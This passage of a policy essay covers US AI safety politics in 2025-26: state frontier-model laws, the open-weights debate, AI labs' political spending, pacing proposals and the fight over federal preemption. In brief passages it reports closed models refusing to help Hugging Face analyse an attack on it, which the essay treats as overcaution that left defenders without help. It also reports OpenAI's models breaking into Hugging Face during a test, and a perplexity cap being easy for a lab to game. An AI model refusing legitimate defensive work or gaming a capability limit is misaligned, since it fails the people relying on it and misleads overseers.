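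The design then spread to other states, and some of the stricter clauses returned. State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and the AI industry's main super PAC later opposed his campaign for Congress. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 in prohibiting the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53.

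The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline SB 1047 proposed. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California had twice considered and dropped an audit requirement.

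Safety advocates may therefore have lost less in the veto than it seemed. The vetoed bill's requirements for published plans, fast reporting and audits, which open-source developers can accept, are all law somewhere or soon will be. But none of the three laws requires a shutdown switch or holds a developer responsible for what others do with its weights.

### Do open weights make AI safer?

The argument about open weights goes well beyond California. Supporters mainly argue that openness spreads power, because small companies and universities can use a strong model without a large lab's permission and can switch suppliers. They also argue that it lets outsiders look for flaws in the model itself, and that it helps defenders, who can run a model on their own computers and adapt it to their own systems. R Street adds in its letter that safety research has relied on open models, particularly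 research into how models work internally.

Critics reply that a release is permanent and that users can remove the safeguards. The committee's figures on fine-tuning show that changing a model can take very little extra training. The AI Alliance's statement also relies on an imperfect comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a bug in open software, the maintainers publish a fix and responsible users install it. If someone finds that an open-weight model helps with a bioweapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the bioweapon will keep the old one.

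Outside scrutiny is still a benefit of open weights. Outsiders can run experiments on them that a closed lab would never allow, even though nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code.

In July 2026 supporters of open models organised on a much larger scale. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 76 companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, Cisco, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter urging the United States to build an open AI ecosystem. They called open weights "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models can suffer hacks and abuse that are hard to detect, and that relying on a few closed suppliers makes the danger worse. They also acknowledged "real and distinct risks", since anyone can modify an open model after its release.

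Three days later, 37 companies, including Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to make a similar case about cybersecurity. Their best example came from a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test and Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models. The closed models refused, apparently because the data looked like preparation for another attack. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face ran on its own servers, answered the questions and recommended defences.

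This incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can switch off. It also counts against the idea that closed models are safe, because the attackers were a closed lab's own systems. But GLM 5.2 was useful because it didn't refuse, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. We can't tell from one incident whether defenders or attackers gain more from such models.

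Many signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Chinese open-weight models had nearly caught up with American ones that summer, and companies that buy AI, or sell chips and cloud services for it, benefit when good models are cheap. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, so they gave up little by signing. Companies can support the letter's goal of preventing restrictions without publishing any weights themselves.

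Four months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency didn't consider them novel, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

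The finding supports the critics' point that criminals use open models and save money by doing so. It doesn't show how many attacks would have stopped without open models, since some attackers were using resold access instead. An American law also wouldn't remove the Chinese models people have already downloaded. The advice about good security encourages supporters of openness, because it means defenders can keep up if they take basic precautions.

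None of this evidence is about the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A company can repair its software within days of an attack, but nobody can repair the human body that quickly after an engineered virus is released. Welcoming open models for cybersecurity is consistent with wanting tests for biological risks before anyone publishes the weights. The American government does neither very systematically. In August it told companies that it wouldn't test open-weight models for now.

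### Won over, or only quiet?

Thresholds and exemptions seem to have quieted most startups without winning their support. Of the 21 organisations that opposed SB 1047 in June 2024, or opposed it unless amended, eight were registered against SB 53 and the other 13 were on neither its list of opponents nor its list of supporters. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small companies, dropped its opposition but did not register support. The AI Alliance is on neither list. The lists come from different stages of the two bills and may omit some letters, but they contain little sign that opponents became supporters.

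A few startups did become active members of the coalition. The founders of Elicit and Scorecard publicly praised SB 53. The exemptions can't have won Elicit over, because it had also supported SB 1047. Scorecard sells tools for testing AI agents, so it might well gain customers if companies have to test more. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, gave SB 53 some credit for considering startups but still objected that it regulated how companies develop AI.

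The thresholds probably didn't quieten the opposition, since SB 1047 already exempted nearly every startup and its opponents still fought it to the end. SB 53 differed more in leaving out liability, the release ban and the shutdown duty. Newsom's expert group also helped, because it gave a prominent critic a part in designing the replacement. So much changed at once that nobody can say how much each change mattered. But exempting small companies clearly wasn't enough while the same bill threatened the large company whose model they were using.

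CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, was the closest thing to a side payment, a benefit added to win over a reluctant partner. But it still had no construction money under SB 53, when the state estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million. A funded cluster would have been a fairer test of whether benefits can win startups' support.

Startups' silence was enough for SB 53 to pass, because limiting opposition to a bill matters more than winning many supporters. Silence is less useful for defending the law afterwards. A startup that SB 53 doesn't regulate loses nothing if Congress overrides it, and the July letter shows how quickly companies can organise when they think someone may restrict the models they rely on.

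## Are AI labs allies, funders or opponents?

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic funded a campaign for safety rules, asked California to soften a safety bill, and was sued by plaintiffs who want to stop it from building better models. OpenAI's president funded the main opponents of state safety laws, while some of the company's employees gave to a group that wants to make such money politically damaging to accept. Advocates who classify each lab as either an ally or an opponent will therefore misjudge some of what it does.

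### Company money and personal money

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Republican and Democratic strategists founded the nonprofit to promote AI safeguards. Axios (2026) reports that it has ties to three super PACs backing candidates across the political spectrum. Anthropic lets the group spend both gifts on public education and policy work, but not on anyone's election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

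The condition has a limited effect because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. But Public First Action depends on Anthropic less than its critics tend to assume. At the end of June, the group said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, or about a quarter. Even if nobody else gave after that, Anthropic's July gift would have raised its share to about 40%. Nonprofits of this kind don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't tell who gave the rest.

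In February, Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards and that there were few organised efforts on the other side. In July, Anthropic (2026) added that it wanted to draw more attention to the debate. That aim is risky for a safety-minded donor if Leicht is right that advocates lose influence over their own allies as voters pay more attention to AI.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future was personal money, half from each of them. According to Gizmodo's summary of his interview with Wired, Greg Brockman wanted to encourage government support for AI while the technology was getting bad press. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

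Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give it $50 million, but the second half never came. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and that no outside group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

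*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the retreat to staff pressure, while Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside the company. Stan reports that some OpenAI staff promised Guardrails Alliance a total of over $200,000 that July. In late 2025, Leicht had thought it "highly plausible" that people at OpenAI would fund the other side. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street also fund Dream NYC, which Gage lists as an ally of the Public First network.

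| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First network | $1 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| OpenAI employees | Personal | Guardrails Alliance | More than $200,000 pledged |
| OpenAI | Company | Super PACs and candidates | Nothing, by its own account |
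| Meta | Company | Its own network | More than $110 million |

Some critics don't distinguish company money from executives' personal money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the donors who together gave more than $180 million before the midterms, so it seems to count Brockman's money as the company's. This is partly reasonable, because much of Brockman's wealth depends on OpenAI's value and a rule that helps the company helps him too. But the distinction helps predict what a lab will do. A company gift commits the company to defending a position in public, whereas OpenAI could easily disown Leading the Future because Brockman's donation was personal.

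### Two opposite charges of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

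Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, noting that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the dispute as part of a growing rift in Silicon Valley, with LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman taking Anthropic's side.

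Critics on the left make a different charge against all the labs. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's money dominates the debate over its own regulation, companies tend to get the policies they paid for and the public's concerns come second. It makes no exception for labs that ask for stricter rules.

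Sacks fears that capture will produce too many rules, while the left mostly fears that it will produce too few, or the wrong ones. The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* were closer to the left's view. They mainly worried about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned ordinary advocacy, ten mentioned company influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information that outsiders need.

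A lab can do any of these things while sincerely wanting regulation. Anthropic's gifts are a form of agenda-setting. In February it listed four priorities it shared with Public First Action: transparency about models, a federal framework, controls on chip exports, and rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. None of them is about bias or surveillance, so an AI ethics researcher might object to the list even if every item is sensible. The interviews by Wei and colleagues only show what experts believe about company influence, not how often it changed a law.

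### What would the rules cost Anthropic and its rivals?

If Anthropic is using regulation to hurt its competitors, the rules it supports should cost those competitors more than they cost Anthropic. Whether they do depends on the rule.

**Transparency laws** do little to help Anthropic in this way. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 exempts nearly all startups from the heaviest duties. The law demands little new from Anthropic, which had already published a safety framework, but its largest rivals had also promised at Seoul to publish theirs. Anthropic endorsed the bill only three weeks before Newsom signed it, which does not suggest that it was "principally responsible" for the law. Its clearest influence in California was in helping to soften the earlier SB 1047, which is closer to what Wei's experts feared than to Sacks's concern.

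**Testing and security rules** could do more harm to smaller rivals. By July Anthropic considered transparency "insufficient" and wanted developers of dangerous models to test them, submit the results to independent evaluators and maintain strong security. Much of the cost of complying would be about the same for every developer. For illustration, a cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab earning $20 billion but 4% for one earning $500 million. A revenue threshold protects small startups, but not a company that has just passed it and hopes to catch up with the leaders.

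A government power to block models would probably hurt the leading labs most, since their models would be the first to look dangerous. Something similar had already happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made it take two of its top models offline. A month later, Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million and said that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the most dangerous models. Under Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, a company should drop its support for a rule once the rule starts to hurt it. Anthropic's continued support is some evidence against the simple version of the charge that labs back regulation for their own gain. It isn't conclusive, because a lab that has just lost two products to an improvised decision may well prefer a formal procedure with published criteria.

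**Export controls and curbs on distillation** have the most obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic wants governments to restrict it, along with sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that authoritarian states don't benefit from democracies' technology. Both policies have serious security arguments behind them, but they would also weaken the Chinese labs whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. Some American startups rely on those models.

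The capture charge is therefore weakest against the state transparency laws, the kind of law Sacks was complaining about, and strongest against policies that many China hawks in the administration support. Anthropic's defence that good rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself is true of the first three kinds of rule but doesn't answer the charge about the fourth. An advocate can support a rule that benefits Anthropic, but should check whether the rule would be worth having without that benefit.

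### OpenAI's demands to its critics

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents, to several nonprofits that had criticised the plan.

By October 2025 Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, was general counsel of Encode, a youth-founded group that also sponsored SB 53. That month he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI for private messages about SB 53, including exchanges with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin thought OpenAI could perhaps have defended the subpoena to Encode, but said Musk had never funded or even spoken to the group. He believed OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Musk as a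 pretext to intimidate its critics.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, described a similar demand. He said it amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner organisation the group had talked to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step that any group should expect if it joins someone else's lawsuit, and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

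Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about money. Musk owns a rival lab, and companies do sometimes pay for groups that look independent, as SOMO found in Brussels. The explanation is much less convincing for the messages about SB 53, a transparency bill, because OpenAI could have learned whether Musk was funding Encode without reading what Encode's lawyer wrote to legislators. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might put his career at risk.

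Whatever OpenAI intended, the demands burdened the people who received them. A nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to stop its other work to find a lawyer, while a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the dispute. Groups that talk to whistleblowers also need to be able to promise them confidentiality. Advocates who negotiate with a lab over one bill have to consider that it may ask a court for their messages about the next one.

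### Should safety-minded people work with labs at all?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff at the leading labs to resign. He had signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the heads of three of those labs.

The argument for leaving a lab is that safety staff help it whether or not they make it safer. Their work makes models more reliable and so easier to sell, and their presence reassures recruits, customers and politicians. Someone who disagrees with the company's direction but stays may be improving its reputation.

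On the other hand, people inside a lab know things that outsiders don't and can sometimes use that knowledge. Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model did more to revive American government testing than two years of outside advocacy. The retreat over Leading the Future also suggests that OpenAI's staff have some power over its leaders, which they would lose by resigning. But they won that argument over a donation, and would probably find it harder to win one over whether to train a model, because much more money depends on the answer. Resigning also works best as a threat, which a lab can ignore if it expects to replace the people who make it.

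Amodei had already called for the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models. In September Sacks, who had left the White House job in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability.

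Antitrust law makes joint action difficult, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking it even if their reasons are good. A lab can legally slow down alone, but it risks falling behind rivals that don't. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are themselves the frontier. That underrates Google and the other labs close behind them, but the warning about cartels is fair, because an agreement to hold back dangerous models could also keep prices high and newcomers out.

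On 30 November Amodei did more or less what Sacks had asked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That supports Amodei's case for joint action, since a delay by one lab barely changes when such capabilities arrive.

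Altman and Brockman made their own proposal the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports. Labs would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could move to a higher limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Brockman was proposing limits on AI a year after funding a super PAC that opposes state AI laws. The two positions are compatible if he trusts agreements between labs more than state legislatures, but that may not reassure safety advocates.

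OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so stronger models score lower. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published scores for Anthropic's models and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The model could then become much more capable while its perplexity hardly changed.

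These proposals are more concrete than anything the labs signed in 2023, and Anthropic's delay is a real sacrifice. But none of the proposals lets an outsider stop a lab that changes its mind. Advocates who work with labs can treat them as a first draft of a law, while those who agree with Bengio will think they give politicians another reason to postpone one.

### Allies against preemption, opponents in court

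Public Citizen, the consumer advocacy group, has campaigned beside people close to Anthropic and has also sued Anthropic. The connection runs through several organisations:

1. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action.
2. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, speaks for the Public First network and is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation.
3. During the midterm campaign, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen and the progressive group Demand Progress together petitioned House Democrats to oppose preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* counts more than 25,000 petitions, over 3,000 of them from the districts of the three Democrats who lead the party's AI commission.
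4. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco.

Nothing in this chain shows that Anthropic's money reached Americans for Responsible Innovation, let alone Public Citizen. Carson's two jobs connect the organisations but don't combine their budgets. Sacks could still describe steps 1 to 3 as a lab's influence operation, but step 4 makes it hard to believe that Anthropic was directing everyone involved.

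The plaintiffs suing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Anthropic has used similar warnings to argue for safety rules. If such warnings become evidence against the companies, lawyers may advise executives to say less about danger, which would hurt everyone who relies on labs to report it.

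Public Citizen's behaviour is still consistent, because it wants to restrain AI companies and both state laws and lawsuits are ways to do that. It also criticises the companies' political spending. Rick Claypool, one of its research directors, told Sledge that they had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The petition's signatories didn't have to agree about Anthropic, so Public Citizen could sign it without trusting the lab or anyone the lab funds.

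They are more likely to fall out over a compromise in Congress. Anthropic opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", but J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said in the petition's announcement that Congress should preempt the states "under no circumstances". If Congress offered strict rules for frontier labs in exchange for overriding state laws, Carson would have to choose between the positions of Anthropic, his network's largest known donor, and Public Citizen, his partner in the petition.

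## How did left and right unite to protect state AI laws?

Public Citizen and Anthropic both belong to a much wider alliance that opposes preemption of state AI laws. The alliance formed in about six weeks in 2025 to stop one clause in a budget bill. It won that fight and another in the autumn, but couldn't stop President Trump from issuing an executive order. Its members have found it harder to agree on what they want instead of preemption.

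### The clause in the budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. With a few exceptions, the moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to DLA Piper. It would have applied to laws already in force. The R Street Institute had proposed the idea in 2024, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed it.

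The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, as Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reports. Two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, admitted she hadn't known the clause was there. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes her refusing to vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. She threatened to vote against the whole bill when it came back from the Senate, a serious threat given the one-vote margin.

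Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions have to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort there, therefore tied the moratorium to a $42 billion broadband fund, which states would lose access to if they regulated AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz later narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the new wording still put the $42 billion at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

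Much of the opposition came from Republicans in the states. Half of the 260 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress in June were Republicans, and 17 Republican governors also sent a letter. The governors wrote that they supported the bill and "American AI dominance", but not a clause that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". About 40 state attorneys general also objected.

### One clause, many objections

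Cantwell's office collected the other objections in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Together with what Republicans said, they show how little the members had in common:

| Reason | Who gave it | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|---|
| State powers | Greene, the governors, the National Conference of State Legislatures | Each state's right to make its own laws |
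| Children | Texas state senator Angela Paxton, Common Sense Media, Institute for Family Studies | Laws on deepfake pornography and children's use of technology |
| Artists' rights | Senator Marsha Blackburn | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices and likenesses from AI imitation |
| Labour | The Teamsters, the dockworkers' union | Laws protecting workers from automation |
| Discrimination | Data & Society, National Fair Housing Alliance | Laws on unfair automated decisions |
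| Distrust of large technology firms | Bannon, Public Citizen, Consumer Federation of America | Some check on companies they consider too powerful |
| Catastrophic risk | Safety advocates, though seldom in public | State rules for the most capable models |

These groups wanted to protect different laws from the same clause, so they only had to agree on opposing it. They could still disagree after they won. Paxton told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state" with protections for children. California could regulate much more strictly, whereas a national law would have forced the groups to choose between the two approaches.

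The clause drew many of its opponents because it was so broad. Its term "automated decision systems" could include software that sets rents or drives cars, so even a highway safety group opposed it. If the moratorium had covered only laws like SB 1047, most of these groups would have had little reason to care.

### A compromise that lasted a day

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz, a five-year moratorium that would exempt state laws on children's online safety and artists' voices and likenesses unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that Blackburn also hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act. The deal could have satisfied two of the alliance's main concerns and kept a crucial Republican vote.

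That evening LawAI published Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025), which found a flaw in the exemption. Because of a comma before the "burden" condition, the condition seemed to apply to every law on the list. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so its burden falls disproportionately on AI companies, and the exemption probably wouldn't have covered it. Even if a court disagreed, companies could have spent years suing. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it only named examples of general laws that were already exempt. More than 130 organisations sided with LawAI's reading, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

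Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* recounts the deal's collapse on Monday. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with friends in the administration, persuaded Bannon to give the first hour of his show to the moratorium. Davis said that 3,000 listeners then contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also asked Trump's staff to keep the president from endorsing the deal.

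At 8 p.m. Blackburn withdrew, warning that the text "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the Democrats' side to 50 votes, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, made it 51. Trump stayed silent, and at about 4 a.m. the remaining Republicans gave up.

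The final vote of 99 to 1 exaggerates how many senators the alliance had persuaded. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it. Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* relays a claim by Neil Chilson, a supporter of preemption, that Republicans arranged the near-unanimous vote to save face.

### What did safety advocates contribute?

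Bannon and Davis took credit for the victory. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, agreed with their account. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gives much of the credit to safety groups, particularly LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Advocates had sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon's listeners were calling.

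The two accounts are compatible. LawAI gave Blackburn a reason to abandon the deal, and Bannon promised her political support if she did. Her statement mentioned children and creators, as the analysis had, and also conservatives, whom Davis had accused technology companies of silencing. But both efforts happened on the same day, so their timing can't show which mattered more.

Safety advocates hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, their main concern. Encode had sponsored SB 1047 because of it, but its published objection to the moratorium was about deepfake pornography and fraud against the elderly. Amodei came closer to the subject in an op-ed, arguing that ten years was far too long when AI could fundamentally change the world within two. Mowshowitz was glad to win but called the debate "terrible" because nobody on either side offered a long-term plan for governing AI. He also thinks it is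 fair to fight a bad bill with arguments that aren't one's main worry, but that supporters of a good bill need to explain its real purpose.

Transformer thinks a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. This is a guess, but Blackburn's behaviour supports it. She accepted the compromise while she thought it protected children and musicians, even though it would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk.

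### The second attempt

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, proposed adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the proposal the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that Scalise and Sacks led the effort, which targeted emerging rules in New York and California.

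NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* describes how most of the summer's opponents returned within the week. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said the plan would take away his state's sovereignty. Bannon complained that its supporters wanted to avoid a debate, and Warren called it a "massive giveaway to Big Tech". Democrats also had more power this time, because a defence bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Markey and Warren reminded their colleagues that they had "direct control" over whether it passed.

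On 24 November the super PAC Leading the Future launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state laws. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, ran the campaign, and the arm's director, Nathan Leamer, claimed "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Build American AI advertised national standards as a way to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. The alliance on the other side was also concerned about all three.

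Three days before the campaign began, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption, released a poll that seemed to contradict Leamer. YouGov had asked 1,000 voters whether they supported or opposed Congress using "a military spending bill" to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Voters opposed it by 57% to 19%, with 24% unsure. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, and Harris voters by 70% to 14%.

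The wording probably increased the opposition. It mentioned the defence bill, which some people may have considered the wrong place for an AI law, and didn't mention national standards that could replace the state laws. On 26 November YouGov asked 14,928 adults a simpler question (*Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states*, 2025). No two of the five answers made up more than half of the responses, so opposition was probably below 57%. Leamer could still be right that voters want a national law, because people can want one without wanting to lose the state laws first.

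Congressional negotiators dropped preemption from the defence bill in early December. Jones's *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA* quotes the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, who blamed the White House and technology companies for talking only to Republican leaders and ignoring ordinary members of both parties.

### The executive order

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and money. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it works in four ways:

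1. The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance by arguing that they interfere with trade between states.
2. The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose some of their remaining broadband money, and other agencies consider similar conditions for their grants.
3. Two federal regulators, for communications and for consumer protection, look for ways in which federal rules could override state ones.
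4. White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order tells the advisers that their proposed law should not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Trump may have learned from the events of July, since the child-safety exemption was an obvious way to win over people like Paxton and Blackburn. But the exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. Artists got only a general promise that a national framework should respect copyrights.

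The alliance had beaten preemption twice by denying it votes in Congress, but an executive order doesn't need any. Several Republicans disliked the way the president had gone around Congress but avoided criticising him directly, according to Raw Story's summary of reporting by The Hill. In April 2026 White House officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon their AI bills, Axios reports. In June a bipartisan draft bill in Congress proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

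### From blocking a law to proposing one

By then, several conservative groups were arguing for AI safety in terms that Republicans might accept. The Alliance for Secure AI, run by the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, warns about immediate harms and existential threats. The AI Policy Network lobbies both parties, and the Institute for Family Studies focuses on children and families. Humans First, the group with Tea Party roots, organises activists and pastors.

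Religion gives some conservatives a reason of their own to worry about advanced AI. Steinhauser told Woolf that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors". These objections resemble safety advocates' fear of superhuman AI more than concerns about copyright or deepfakes do. But religious conservatives disagree among themselves. In May 2025, a group of ministers told the White House that they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly".

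In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to unite these groups around its own demand. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement didn't specify who would enforce the ban or decide when scientists agreed.

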